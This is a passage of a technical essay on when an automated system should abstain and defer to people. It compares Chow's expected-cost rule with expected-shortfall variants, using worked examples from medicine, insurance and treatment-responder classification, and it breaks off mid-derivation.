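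4. Both expressions are straight lines in t. The smaller of two straight lines is a concave function, and it stays concave after averaging over inputs and adding t.
5. A concave function on an interval is lowest at one of the ends, so the best t is either 0 or d.
6. At t = 0, the system abstains when p(x) · E[C|x] > d, which is Chow's rule. The sum is that rule's average loss divided by 1 − β.
7. At t = d, abstaining contributes nothing, while committing contributes something wherever an error costing more than d is possible. The system abstains on all such inputs, and the sum is d.

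Minimising pooled expected shortfall leads either to Chow's rule, unchanged, or to abstaining wherever an error is possible. Chow's rule is optimal when its average loss is below (1 − β)d. Changing the tail fraction cannot make the system slightly more cautious, or more cautious only where the stakes are high.

In the running example, Chow's rule commits on every request, with an average loss of 0.203. The system therefore keeps Chow's rule at tail fractions above 20.3%, such as 25%, and abstains on every request at lower ones, such as 5%.

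| Policy | Average loss | Expected shortfall, worst 25% | Worst 5% | Worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit on everything | 0.203 | 0.81 | 4.06 | 10.5 |
| Abstain on rare requests only | 0.208 | 0.83 | 4.16 | 10.0 |
| Abstain on routine requests only | 0.995 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.50 |
| Abstain on everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Abstaining on only the rare requests, as the cautious operator was tempted to do, is never the best of the four policies. At the 25% and 5% levels, its expected shortfall is worse than that of committing on everything. About one outcome in 200,000 is an error on a rare request, while nearly one in fifty is an error on a routine request. The tail therefore consists mostly of routine errors, and a hundred abstentions add more cost to it than they remove.

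The decision on a rare request also depends on which other requests are in the pool. If a separate system handled the 100 rare requests, its average loss from committing would be 0.5, and at a tail fraction of 25% it would abstain on all of them. When the same requests are pooled with 9,900 routine ones, the system answers them. The rare requests and the cost of an error are the same in both cases, so an operator could change how cautious the system is by changing which department handles which requests.

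Although expected shortfall is designed to capture tail risk, this calculation uses only the mean of C on each input, not its spread. An error that always costs 1,000 leads to the same decision as one that usually costs 1 and has a small chance of costing a million, provided the means are equal. The spread drops out because, when t is no larger than the smallest error cost, every error costs at least t, so the average excess over t depends only on the mean.

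### Classifiers that cannot abstain

In *Boosted CVaR Classification*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found a similar result for classifiers that must always answer. In their setting, every error costs 1 and each input has one correct label. The expected shortfall of a deterministic classifier, one that always gives the same answer to the same input, is then the smaller of 1 and its error rate divided by the tail fraction. A deterministic classifier with the lowest error rate therefore also has the lowest expected shortfall, so training for the tail can't achieve a lower expected shortfall than training for the average.

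Zhai and colleagues get around this by choosing among several models at random for each answer. Suppose five models are each right on 90% of inputs, and at least four of the five are right on every input. A single model has an expected shortfall of 1 at a tail fraction of 10%, because its errors make up the whole tail. With a random choice among the five, no input has an error probability above 20%, and the expected shortfall falls to 0.2, although the average accuracy is still 90%.

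The improvement depends on averaging over the random choice before ranking the inputs. One answer in ten is still wrong, and a person who receives a wrong answer gains nothing from having had an 80% chance of a right one. Randomising only spreads the errors more evenly over inputs, which may be valuable for fairness. It also wouldn't help with abstention when the operator ranks actual outcomes. For a fixed t, the pooled objective is linear in the probability of abstaining on an input, so always committing or always abstaining on that input does at least as well as choosing between them at random.

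Zhai and colleagues trained models in sequence, giving more weight each time to examples that earlier models had got wrong, and then used a linear program to choose how often to use each model. They tested the method on records of criminal reoffending, photographs of faces and two standard sets of small images. For small tail fractions, it achieved a much lower expected shortfall than a single model. For large ones, it almost always used the first model, which was trained in the ordinary way. Improving results in the tail reduced accuracy on the majority of examples. Zhai and colleagues also warn that people can exploit a randomised system, for example by resubmitting a credit application until the system approves it.

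### When some losses are smaller than the abstention cost

The all-or-nothing result depends on no loss falling strictly between 0 and d. If some losses do, the best t can also lie between 0 and d. In that case, the system abstains on an input with a fixed error cost C above t if p(x) exceeds (d − t)/(C − t), instead of Chow's d/C.

Suppose the system in the running example also handles 10,000 minor requests. It is wrong on half of them, and each error costs 0.6. It always commits on these requests, since even a certain error costs less than abstaining. At a tail fraction of 25%, the formula gives 1.006 at t = 0, 0.980 at t = 0.6 and 1 at t = 1, so the best t is 0.6. The abstention threshold falls from 10% to 4.3% for routine requests and from 0.1% to 0.04% for rare ones. The system is wrong on 2% of routine requests and 0.05% of rare ones, so it now commits on the routine requests and abstains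 on the rare ones.

This is what the cautious operator wanted, but it has little to do with catastrophe. Minor losses of 0.6 now fill the tail up to its edge. When the system abstains on any request, the resulting loss of 1 pushes one of these out, so the abstention adds only 0.4 to the tail total, less than before. If the system were wrong on 40% of the minor requests instead of 50%, there would be too few minor losses to fill the tail. The best t would return to 0, and the system would commit on the rare requests again. Abstaining on them had little benefit in any case, lowering the expected shortfall from 0.982 to 0.980.

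The new threshold is also not much more sensitive to the stakes than Chow's. Dividing (d − t)/(C − t) by d/C gives (1 − t/d)/(1 − t/C), which approaches 1 − t/d as C grows. With t at 0.6, the new threshold is 43% of Chow's when an error costs 10, and 40% when it costs 1,000 or a million. The new rule would also abstain on a routine request with a 5% chance of error, on which Chow's rule would commit.

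### Taking each request separately

An operator who thinks that pooling misses the point can apply expected shortfall to each input on its own. Abstaining has a certain loss of d, so its expected shortfall is d. Committing leads to a loss of C with probability p(x) and no loss otherwise. If p(x) is no larger than the tail fraction, all the possible errors fit inside the tail, and the expected shortfall of committing is p(x) · E[C|x]/(1 − β). If p(x) is larger, the tail contains nothing but errors, each costing at least d, so abstaining is at least as good. The system therefore abstains when

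p(x) > (1 − β) · d / E[C|x]

This is Chow's threshold multiplied by the tail fraction. Like the pooled results, it follows directly from the definition and does not come from the literature.

| | Routine requests | Rare requests |
|---|---|---|
| Error probability | 2% | 0.05% |
| Chow's threshold | 10% | 0.1% |
| Threshold at a tail fraction of 25% | 2.5% | 0.025% |
| Threshold at a tail fraction of 5% | 0.5% | 0.005% |

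With a tail fraction of 25%, the system commits on routine requests and abstains on rare ones, and with 5% it abstains on both. Lowering the tail fraction shrinks every threshold by the same factor, so an operator could get the same decisions from the expected-cost rule by setting the abstention cost to 0.25 or 0.05 instead of 1. The rare requests change first only because they were already closer to their threshold. If the system were wrong on 0.01% of rare requests, a tail fraction of 15% would make it abstain on routine requests and commit on rare ones.

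Applying expected shortfall to each input therefore justifies abstaining more often on rare high-stakes requests only to the extent that it justifies abstaining more often on everything. Someone who accepts that the true loss from an abstention is 1 needs a reason to act as if it were 0.25. The usual appeal to risk aversion gives no reason specific to catastrophes, since the same factor applies to an error with a loss of 10.

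Several optimisation papers discuss the conflict between pooled and separate expected shortfall in general terms. *Risk-averse Decision Making with Contextual Information* (2025) gives examples in which the policy with the best pooled expected shortfall is not the best one for every input. The same happens in the running example at a tail fraction of 25%, where the pooled version favours committing on the rare requests and the separate version favours abstaining. *Learning Decision-Focused Uncertainty Sets in Robust Optimization* (2023) describes limiting the expected shortfall for each input as desirable, but uses a joint limit over all inputs instead because the distribution of outcomes for a single input may be hard to estimate. Deciding whether to abstain requires only the error probability and the mean error cost, but both are hard to estimate when errors are rare.

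A third possibility, common in research on fairness, is to compute each input's expected loss and average the largest of these losses. This never justifies more caution than Chow's rule. Chow's rule already minimizes the expected loss on every input, so no other policy can lower that average.

| What the operator ranks | Optimal rule when errors cost at least d | Running example, worst 25% | Running example, worst 5% |
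|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of all requests together | Chow's rule, or abstaining wherever an error is possible | commit on everything | abstain on everything |
| Possible outcomes of each request separately | Chow's threshold times the tail fraction | abstain on rare requests only | abstain on everything |
| Expected losses of all requests | Chow's rule | commit on everything | commit on everything |

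Löhr and colleagues prefer to pool outcomes across patients. They object that if an analyst computes expected shortfall for each patient and then averages, good results for most patients can hide terrible results for a few. They argue that pooling prevents this because any large enough group of high losses enters the tail, wherever it comes from. The objection is sound when a single model must serve all patients and improving it for some makes it worse for others. It is weaker when the system can choose freely on each input whether to abstain, because minimising the average then means minimising expected shortfall for every patient. Pooling also does little to protect the rare requests in the running example, because errors on them are far too few to fill even a 1% tail.

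### Expected shortfall with uncertain probabilities

All these rules take the error probability as known. If the system has never seen an error on some kind of input, it may estimate the probability as zero, and dividing zero by a small tail fraction still gives zero. Löhr and colleagues address this by combining expected shortfall with credal sets, which contain every probability distribution that the evidence leaves plausible. Their method counts how many similar training cases had each outcome and keeps every distribution that explains those cases nearly as well as the best one. With few similar cases, many distributions remain. The system then fixes t, computes each action's average excess over t under the least favourable distribution in the set, and picks the action with the lowest value.

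They tested the method on a simulated car that must cross a grid. The direct route passes through three hazardous cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so about 27% of drives on it end in a crash. A longer detour is safe and always scores 14 points, which makes it similar to abstaining. The direct route scores 20.4 on average, so a driver that maximises the average score takes it. A driver that maximises the average score over the worst 10% of drives takes the detour if it knows the crash probabilities.

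The direct route scores 32 without a crash and about −11 with one, so the expected score favours the detour only if the chance of a crash is above about 42%. Averaging over only the worst 10% of outcomes lowers this threshold to about 4.2%, a tenfold reduction that follows the same pattern as the thresholds for abstention. The experiment therefore shows expected shortfall producing more caution than expected cost does, at a loss of 6.4 points a drive, but it concerns a frequent accident rather than a rare one.

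The car estimated crash probabilities from recorded visits to each hazardous cell. When no crash had been recorded, the version that combined expected shortfall with a single estimate put the crash probability at zero and drove straight through. The version with credal sets allowed for a crash probability as high as 85% after one visit without a crash, 21% after eight and 9% after twenty. It took the detour throughout and never crashed. On a larger map, where the direct route had a 13.5% chance of a crash, the single-estimate version needed about 167 visits to each hazardous cell before it reliably took the detour.

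The detour was attractive only because the car had data on it. Each ordinary cell had 1,000 recorded visits without a crash, but the worst plausible chance of a crash somewhere on the detour was still 4.6%. With fewer visits, the detour would have looked dangerous too. Similarly, an operator with no records of how well people handle a certain kind of case cannot assume that it is safe to abstain and hand the case to a person.

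A simulated hospital is closer to automated triage. The system must send each patient home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care, at the following costs.

| True condition | Send home | Treat for flu | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Flu | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Sepsis | 20 | 14 | 2 |

A quarter of the septic patients look almost healthy. Another 15% have an unusual presentation that occurs almost entirely among healthy people in the training data, because Löhr and colleagues removed all but about 6 of the 120 septic cases of this kind. A system that minimised expected cost using its estimated probabilities had a mean cost of 1.63 and an expected shortfall of 10.2. Using credal sets raised the mean cost to 1.97 and lowered the expected shortfall to 6.7.

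Without credal sets, the same tail rule sent nearly every patient to intensive care, at roughly three times the mean cost. This resembles the all-or-nothing result for pooled outcomes, although here intensive care costs between 2 and 8 rather than a fixed amount. Admitting every patient would give an expected shortfall of 8 and, given the mix of patients, a mean cost of about 5.8. An operator who applies expected shortfall to poor probability estimates may therefore abstain on nearly every case, at a high mean cost, and still have a worse tail than a more selective system.

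The advantage of credal sets depended on the lack of data. When the training set contained 30 of the unusual septic cases instead of 6, the single-estimate rule no longer admitted almost everyone. An alternative that built credal sets from disagreements among ten neural networks did slightly better than the new method, with an expected shortfall of 6.36 against 6.49. When the training set contained none of the unusual septic cases, a network trained directly on its worst losses failed as badly as the ordinary one, while the new method's expected shortfall rose only to 6.9. Löhr and colleagues designed both the simulated patients and the method, so how much it would help in a real hospital is unknown.

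Tests on microscope images of tissue gave similar results. As the researchers corrupted the images more heavily, the method matched or beat its competitors on expected shortfall at tail fractions of 1%, 5% and 20%, with only a small increase in mean loss on clean images. The advantage was much smaller when the scoring rule capped the penalty for a confident mistake at 2 than when it set no limit.

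These experiments make a reasonable case for caution where evidence is thin, but thin evidence and high stakes are different reasons for abstaining. A system can have little evidence about a trivial request and plenty about a dangerous one. In the running example, the error probabilities are known, so a credal set would contain a single distribution and change nothing.

### The effect on probabilities

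Both Chow's rule and the version with smaller thresholds need accurate error probabilities, but training a model to minimise expected shortfall can make those probabilities inaccurate. Löhr and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, reporting the true probabilities no longer minimises the objective when some outcomes have losses above t and others do not. Losses below t add nothing to the objective, so moving probability from the likely outcome to the unlikely one lowers the objective until the loss on the likely outcome reaches t.

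In their example, the true probabilities of two outcomes are 80% and 20%, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurs, and t is 0.5. The best report is 61% and 39%. It stays the same whenever the true probability of the more likely outcome is above 61%, as long as the other outcome is possible. A model trained this way would report a 39% chance of error both for a routine request with a true chance of 2% and for a rare one with a true chance of 0.05%, so no abstention threshold on the reported probability could separate them.

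In *On the Calibration of Conditional-Value-at-Risk*, Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024) write expected shortfall as the average loss, plus β times the average loss in the tail, minus β times the average loss outside it. They split each part into calibration error, which is the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, and refinement error, which is high when predictions do little to separate one outcome from another. They conclude that minimising expected shortfall reduces both errors in the tail at the expense of predictions outside it.

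Losses outside the tail don't affect expected shortfall, although the minus sign seems to reward them. These cases make up a fraction β of the total, so their losses enter the overall average with a weight of β, and the last term cancels them exactly. Predictions on these cases can therefore get worse without raising expected shortfall until their losses are large enough to enter the tail, and they will get worse if that helps the model elsewhere.

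The accompanying simulation does not show this drawback. Verma and colleagues generated 5,000 patients, a fifth of whom had a disease, and fitted a simple logistic model in two ways. Minimising expected shortfall instead of average loss reduced the calibration error from 6.4% to 3.7% for the whole population and from 21.1% to 7.5% for patients with the disease. But they used a tail fraction of 70%, so training excluded only the easiest 30% of cases, and a disease that affects one person in five is not rare. The result for patients with the disease is also hard to interpret. Since they all have it, even a perfectly calibrated model would look badly calibrated if it gave some of them a 60% chance of having it.

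Verma and colleagues suggest using expected shortfall to fine-tune language models for particular safety-critical tasks, but not to train general-purpose models, because those must also do well on ordinary requests. For a system that abstains, it seems safer to leave expected shortfall out of training altogether, estimate the probabilities as accurately as possible and apply any extra caution when the system decides whether to commit. An operator can then change the tail fraction without retraining the model and see how many more abstentions each change produces.

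Heavy tails limit both approaches. The guarantee that Verma and colleagues cite for estimating expected shortfall from a sample requires a tail index above 2, far higher than the published estimates for cyber incidents and nuclear accidents. It does not hold at an index of 1.5, even though the mean exists there and the formulas for abstention still apply.

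## Algorithmic insurance and the expected shortfall of total losses

A hospital or business pays for its errors out of a budget that covers many decisions, so the danger is a large total loss. Neither version of expected shortfall in the previous section ranks total losses. An operator could instead add up the losses over a batch of requests, or over a year, and average the worst 5% of possible totals.

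Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021), in *Algorithmic Insurance*, do this for companies that are liable for a classifier's mistakes. Their method moves the threshold at which the classifier labels a case positive. It does not model abstention, but the same measure leads to a rule for abstaining.

### Liability for missed cancers

The model sums the cost of false positives and missed positives over all the cases a classifier handles in a year, for many scenarios that differ in how much each kind of error costs. Expected shortfall is lowest when the classifier labels as positive every case whose probability of being positive exceeds K/(K + L), where K and L are the average costs of a false positive and a missed positive in the worst 5% of scenarios. The same formula minimises expected cost when K and L are averaged over all scenarios.

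The two thresholds therefore differ only if the ratio of the costs changes in bad years. A bad year that multiplies every cost by the same factor does not change the threshold, however small the tail fraction. If the ratio does change, a smaller tail fraction can raise or lower the threshold.

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki apply the model to mammography, using 1,000 scenarios. A false alarm costs $1,191 in further tests at a screening programme and $2,516 at a diagnostic clinic. A missed cancer costs the company nothing unless it leads to a paid malpractice claim, which they assume happens 2% of the time. The table's expected losses under the expected-cost threshold are calculated from their other figures.

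| | Screening, expected cost | Screening, expected shortfall | Diagnosis, expected cost | Diagnosis, expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a missed cancer relative to a false alarm | 10 | 82 | 10 | 44 |
| Examinations flagged | 0.8% | 15.9% | 36.8% | 71.0% |
| Cancers found | 16% | 67% | 86% | 98% |
| Expected annual loss | about $4.5 million | $10.9 million | about $7 million | $8.9 million |
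| Average loss in the worst 5% of scenarios | $33 million | $22 million | $17 million | $10 million |

In screening, the company accepts about $6.4 million more in expected losses each year to lower its average loss in the worst scenarios by $11 million. The higher threshold would be a strange choice for a hospital, since it finds only 16% of cancers. American screening programmes find 87% and recall 11.6% of women.

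This figure is low mostly because the model counts only the company's own expenses as the cost of an error. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki acknowledge that clinics, unlike the company, value detection for its own sake. Adding roughly $90,000 to the cost of each missed cancer, for the harm to the patient, would make the expected-cost threshold about the same as the one based on expected shortfall. The case study is therefore weak evidence that expected cost needs a supplement.

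The results also depend on how bad the worst scenarios are. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki chose four levels of severity by judgement and then rescaled the upper two to match published statistics on malpractice payments. Without the rescaling, the screening system would flag 2.9% of examinations instead of 15.9%.

### What one decision adds to a bad total

Applying the same measure to abstention requires dividing the expected shortfall of the total loss among the individual decisions. Tasche (2007) gives the standard method for banks in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios*. Each part's contribution is its average loss in the cases where the total loss is in the tail, and the contributions add up to the expected shortfall of the total. The rule for abstaining follows by direct calculation.

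1. Call one possible outcome of the whole batch a run. The tail consists of the worst 1 − β of runs.
2. An abstention loses d in every run, so it contributes d.
3. A committed request with a fixed error cost C contributes C times the probability of an error on it in a tail run.
4. By Bayes' rule, that probability is p(x) · P(tail | error)/(1 − β), where P(tail | error) is the chance that the total is in the tail given an error on this request.
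5. Writing w for P(tail | error)/(1 − β), the contribution is w · p(x) · C. It exceeds d when p(x) > d/(w · C).

This is Chow's threshold divided by w. An error large enough on its own to put the total in the tail has a w of 1/(1 − β), or 20 at a tail fraction of 5%. A small error hardly changes the chance of a bad total, so its w is close to 1. The threshold therefore falls mainly for high-stakes inputs, whereas applying expected shortfall to each request separately divided every threshold by 20.

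In the running example, routine errors cost 1,980 in a typical run, and their total rarely differs from that by more than 300. A single rare error adds 1,000. At least one rare error occurs in 4.9% of runs, so these runs make up nearly all of the worst 5%.

| | Commit on everything | Abstain on rare requests |
|---|---|---|
| Mean total | 2,030 | 2,080 |
| Expected shortfall of the total, worst 5% | about 2,990 | about 2,370 |
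| Contribution of routine requests | 1,990 | 2,270 |
| Contribution of rare requests | 1,000 | 100 |

Abstaining on the rare requests raises the mean by 50 and lowers expected shortfall by about 620. The cautious operator wanted this policy, and here the size of a rare error favours it. Abstaining on the routine requests as well would raise the total to 10,000.

Abstaining cuts the contribution of the rare requests by 900 but saves only 620 in total, because the routine contribution rises by 280 as runs with unusually many routine errors now make up the tail. Tasche proves more generally that, for measures such as expected shortfall, removing a part lowers the total risk by less than that part's contribution. Step 5 therefore overstates the benefit of abstaining when a single error is large. If the system abstains on the other rare requests, the exact threshold for a rare request is about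 0.007%, not 0.005%, compared with Chow's threshold of 0.1%. For routine requests, the threshold falls only from 10% to about 9%.

Tasche's formula assumes that the total varies continuously. For totals that move in steps, as in this example, *A tale of two allocations* (2026) describes a version that counts only a share of the runs exactly at the edge of the tail.

### Volume and shared errors

The extra caution depends on how many requests the operator includes when adding up losses. If rare errors are independent, a large enough total will normally include some of them.

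| Requests in the total | Chance of at least one rare error | w for a rare error | Expected shortfall if the system commits on everything | Expected shortfall if it abstains on rare requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.9% | 20 | 2,990 | 2,370 |
| 100,000 | 39% | 4.5 | 22,400 | 21,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 1.9 | 208,800 | 210,900 |

With a million requests, an average run contains about five rare errors, so one more no longer makes a run exceptional. The system should then commit on every request, as under Chow's rule. At 100 million requests, w is about 1.08. When the total covers only one request, w = 20 for both routine and rare requests, which is the separate rule from the previous section.

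In general, when losses are independent and have finite variance, the gap between the expected shortfall of total losses and their mean grows only as the square root of the number of requests. The gap per request therefore shrinks towards zero, and the rule converges to the expected-cost rule. Heavier tails slow this convergence, as they do for a sample mean.

An operator with 10,000 requests a day would abstain on the rare ones if it measured risk by the day, and commit on them if it measured risk by the year. The choice of period has to be based on something other than the requests, such as how long the operator has to replenish its reserves after a loss.

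Independence is doubtful when many copies of one system handle the requests, because the copies share the same flaws. Suppose each rare request still has an error probability of 0.05%, but the errors come from a single hidden flaw, so either every rare request goes wrong or none does. The mean total loss does not change. With a million requests, the expected shortfall of committing rises from 208,800 to about 301,000, while that of abstaining on the rare requests stays at 210,900. The value of w is 20 for any number of requests, so adding requests never brings the rule closer to Chow's.

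Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki build this kind of dependence into their model. They include only the expected number of errors in each scenario, so all the variation comes from conditions that affect every claim in a year, such as the legal climate or the correlated errors of one model version. Doubling the number of patients therefore doubles the loss in every scenario and leaves the threshold unchanged. The model ignores random variation around that expected number, which is important for the diagnostic clinic because it expects only 0.3 paid claims a year for missed cancers, and one claim more or less would dominate its liability.

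Shared errors are the best reason to expect the extra caution to persist in a large deployment. They are also hard to measure, because records of separate mistakes may not include a case in which everything failed at once.

### What the coherence axioms support

The usual argument for expected shortfall over value at risk comes from *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999), which proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have.

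- If one position loses at least as much as another in every outcome, its risk is at least as high.
- Adding a fixed sum of cash lowers the risk by that sum.
- Doubling a position doubles its risk.
- The risk of two positions together is no greater than the sum of their separate risks.

Expected shortfall has all four properties. Value at risk can violate the last one, so a bank could appear safer by splitting itself into parts.

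Expected loss also has all four properties, so the axioms give no reason to replace Chow's rule with one based on expected shortfall, although they count against using value at risk. The third axiom is also doubtful for catastrophes, where a loss twice as large may be far more than twice as bad.

Artzner and colleagues were studying margin rules and similar requirements, which determine how much money a firm must hold against its losses. The survey *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) likewise treats risk as the amount of money that would make a position acceptable. A reserve is meant to cover bad outcomes, so someone setting one has good reason to look only at those. But the decision whether to abstain also affects the good outcomes, and expected shortfall ignores that effect.

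Reserves can still affect the decision, because holding money idle is expensive. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki assume that each dollar of expected shortfall costs a company 32 cents a year, which they get by multiplying an 8% cost of capital by 4, a multiplier borrowed from bank regulation. If the running example's 10,000 requests are a year's work, abstaining on the rare requests lowers expected shortfall by 620 and raises expected loss by 50, so it is worthwhile whenever the annual charge exceeds about 8 cents per dollar. An operator that abstains for this reason is minimising its expected costs, including the cost of capital.

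The same charge does not justify the screening threshold. Lowering expected shortfall by $11 million saves the company about $3.6 million in capital costs but adds $6.4 million in expected losses. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki propose that insurers make the low threshold a condition of cover. They find that a screening company that had been minimising expected loss would be worse off under such a contract, even after counting the benefits of the insurance, and they recommend more flexible terms for such companies. The multiplier is also a guess, because no capital rule for AI liability exists yet.

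### Putting the aversion into the costs

A defender of expected cost can reply that anyone who would abstain on the rare requests to avoid a loss of 1,000 should count that loss as more than 2,000.

This works when one error is enough to cause the damage. Suppose the operator has a reserve of 2,500 and closing the business would cost a further 5,000. A single rare error almost always exhausts the reserve, so its true cost is about 6,000, and under Chow's rule the system should abstain. If the reserve is 3,500, however, it takes two rare errors to close the business, so the cost of one depends on what the system does with the other 99 rare requests. If it commits on all of them, the chance of another error is 4.8%, and the expected cost of closure adds about 240 to the cost of this one. If it abstains on them, closure adds almost nothing, so no fixed cost for a rare error is correct under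 both policies.

The operator can still minimise an expected cost here if the cost is a function of the total loss, but it can no longer decide each request separately.

Some kinds of risk aversion do allow separate decisions. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, looked for every way of summarising a bounded random quantity by one number that adds up over independent quantities and never falls when the quantity becomes larger in the sense of stochastic dominance. They proved that the only ones are the functions

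K_a(L) = (1/a) · log E[e^(aL)]

and weighted averages of them, including the limiting cases of the mean, the maximum and the minimum. A positive a gives large losses extra weight. Expected shortfall is not on the list.

With a single value of a, the operator can apply Chow's rule after replacing each loss L with (e^(aL) − 1)/a. At a = 0.002, an abstention still counts as about 1 and a routine error as about 10, but a rare error counts as 3,195. The threshold falls from 0.1% to 0.03% for rare requests and barely moves for routine ones, so the system abstains only on the rare requests, at any volume, as long as errors are independent. The drawback is that the exponential grows very fast. At the same value of a, a loss of 100,000 would count as more than 10⁸⁹.

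Mu and colleagues also consider a firm whose employees choose independently. Unless all the employees follow the same criterion of this kind, their choices can combine into a result that is stochastically worse than another available one. Applying expected shortfall separately to each request nearly produces such a result. At a tail fraction of 5%, it abstains on all 10,000 requests and loses 10,000 for certain. Committing on all of them would lose about 2,000, with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing more than 10,000.

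Heavy tails rule out most of these options, because the average of e^(aC) is infinite for every positive a when the error cost C has a power-law tail. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics*, studies criteria that add up over independent risks and never favour spreading outcomes further apart around the same mean. If every loss has finite variance, such a criterion must be the expected loss plus a multiple c of the variance. If it must also be finite for losses with a finite mean but infinite variance, it can only be the expected loss.

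In the running example, adding the variance with any c between about 0.001 and 0.41 makes the system abstain on rare requests and commit on routine ones. An operator whose error costs have a tail index between 1 and 2 cannot do this. It must either use expected cost or stop deciding each request independently. Aversion to disaster is therefore hardest to include in the cost assigned to a single error when losses are heavy-tailed.

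### Plans that reverse themselves

Ranking totals by expected shortfall can also lead a system to abandon its own plan when requests arrive one after another. At the start of the batch in the running example, the best plan is to commit on every routine request, because errors on thousands of them largely average out. Suppose the system follows this plan and recalculates before the last request, which is routine. Past losses are now fixed, so the risk on this request cannot average out against others. Committing adds 20 × 2% × 10 = 4 to the expected shortfall of the total and abstaining adds 1, so the system abstains. The reversal would begin by the time 20 routine requests are left, if not earlier, because committing on all 20 adds about 21.5 and abstaining on all 20 adds 20.

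The system has learned nothing new about the last request that would explain the change. Economists call such behaviour time-inconsistent and usually associate it with impatience. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) describes mishandled risk sensitivity as a less familiar cause. Time inconsistency also complicates computation, because the usual method for sequential decisions works backwards from the last decision and assumes that later choices will agree with the original plan. *Optimal Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk in Continuous Time* (2015) avoids this difficulty by optimising over an extra variable. *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* (2002), by Artzner and several co-authors, extends the coherence axioms to risks that unfold over several periods.

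Expected cost never produces these reversals, and neither does K_a with a single a when requests are independent, because the comparison on one request does not depend on how many others remain.

An operator who prefers expected shortfall can choose between two consistent versions, which *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) calls precommitted and nested. The precommitted version always judges risk from the starting point. It fixes t in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula at the beginning and counts only the part of the final total loss above t. Once losses have passed t, every further unit counts equally, whether it comes from an error or an abstention. The system then follows Chow's rule and commits on any rare requests that remain, so it is less cautious after a disaster than before.

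The nested version recalculates expected shortfall at every stage, taking later recalculations into account. If each request is a stage and errors are independent, the nested expected shortfall of the total is the sum of the expected shortfalls of the individual requests. The system then follows the separate rule again and abstains on every request in the running example.

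## Classifying treatment responders with a fixed share of abstentions

The nested version of expected shortfall sends all 10,000 requests in the running example to people, which works only if enough people are available. A hospital has a fixed number of specialists, and a bank's investigators can examine only so many transfers a day. Such an operator can decide which cases should get the available places instead of assigning a cost to each abstention. Expected shortfall appears in the solution even if the operator is not especially averse to disaster.

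### Limits on the number of abstentions

Pietraszek (2004), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, compared three ways to tune a classifier that abstains when a single score falls between two cut-offs. The cost-based model assigns a cost to each abstention, as Chow's rule does. In simulations, this cost strongly affected how often the classifier abstained, and Pietraszek thought it might be hard to estimate if it was not stated.

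The bounded-abstention model does not require a cost for abstaining. It sets a maximum share of abstentions and minimises the average cost of errors over the cases that the classifier decides. If 500 cases arrive an hour and an expert can handle 5 of them, the maximum is 1%. The bounded-improvement model instead sets a maximum average error cost and finds the fewest abstentions that achieve it. Pietraszek suggests using it for medical tests that must meet a given standard.

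The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) lists capping the share of abstentions as one of the objectives in use. It also warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when confidence scores are estimates rather than exact probabilities. A fixed share looks safer here because the system only has to rank its cases correctly.

### Patients who benefit from a treatment

*Treatment Responder Classification with Abstention*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a system that classifies patients by whether they will benefit from a treatment. The system may leave a limited share of patients undecided for further investigation.

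*Classifying Treatment Responders Under Causal Effect Monotonicity* (Kallus, 2019) defines the task for outcomes with two values, such as recovery or no recovery. A responder is someone who would recover with the treatment but not without it. Medical records can't show who is a responder, because each patient either received the treatment or did not. Kallus therefore assumes monotonicity, meaning that the treatment never prevents a recovery. The proportion of responders among similar patients is then their recovery rate with treatment minus their recovery rate without it.

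Suppose there are four groups of equal size, and both kinds of misclassification cost 1.

| Group | Recover if treated | Recover if untreated | Responders | Best classification | Error probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 80% | responder | 20% |
| B | 75% | 25% | 50% | either | 50% |
| C | 70% | 40% | 30% | non-responder | 30% |
| D | 65% | 60% | 5% | non-responder | 5% |

If the system classifies everyone, it misclassifies 26.25% of patients. If it may leave a quarter undecided, it should abstain on group B, misclassifying 13.75% of all patients.

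Individual records also contain some information about who responds. A treated patient who did not recover cannot be a responder, and neither can an untreated patient who recovered. The other two combinations are ambiguous. Kallus uses this information to train a classifier without first estimating the size of the treatment effect. When a coin toss decided who was treated and both kinds of error are equally bad, the conclusive records get three times the weight of the ambiguous ones.

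### The link to expected shortfall

Let r(x) = p(x) · E[C|x] be the conditional risk, the expected loss from committing on input x, and let ρ be the share of inputs on which the system may abstain.

1. If the system never abstains, its average loss is the mean of r.
2. If it abstains on a group of inputs that makes up a share ρ of the total, it removes ρ times the average risk in that group.
3. This amount is largest when the group consists of the inputs with the highest risk. Their average risk is the expected shortfall of r at a tail fraction of ρ.
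4. The lowest possible average loss from errors is therefore the mean of r minus ρ times its expected shortfall.

For the four groups of patients, this gives 26.25% − 0.25 × 50% = 13.75%, as before.

*Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) derives a similar formula for the average over any middle section of a ranked population. If that section includes everything except the worst share ρ, the result is the loss in step 4 divided by 1 − ρ. Pietraszek minimised this same quantity, the average loss over the cases the system decides, so for a given ρ both objectives select the same cases.

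*Treatment Effect Risk* instead uses expected shortfall to measure how a policy change affects the people it harms most. Its study of French job-search counselling found that a small average benefit came with harm to a substantial group. *Learning Robust Treatment Rules for Censored Data* (2024) also uses expected shortfall to make its treatment rules robust, with an AIDS trial as its example. When abstentions are limited, however, the objective is still the average loss, and expected shortfall enters it with a minus sign. For a given mean, a higher expected shortfall is better because the same number of abstentions removes more of the risk.

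The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula shows how close this is to Chow's rule. Substituting it into step 4 gives

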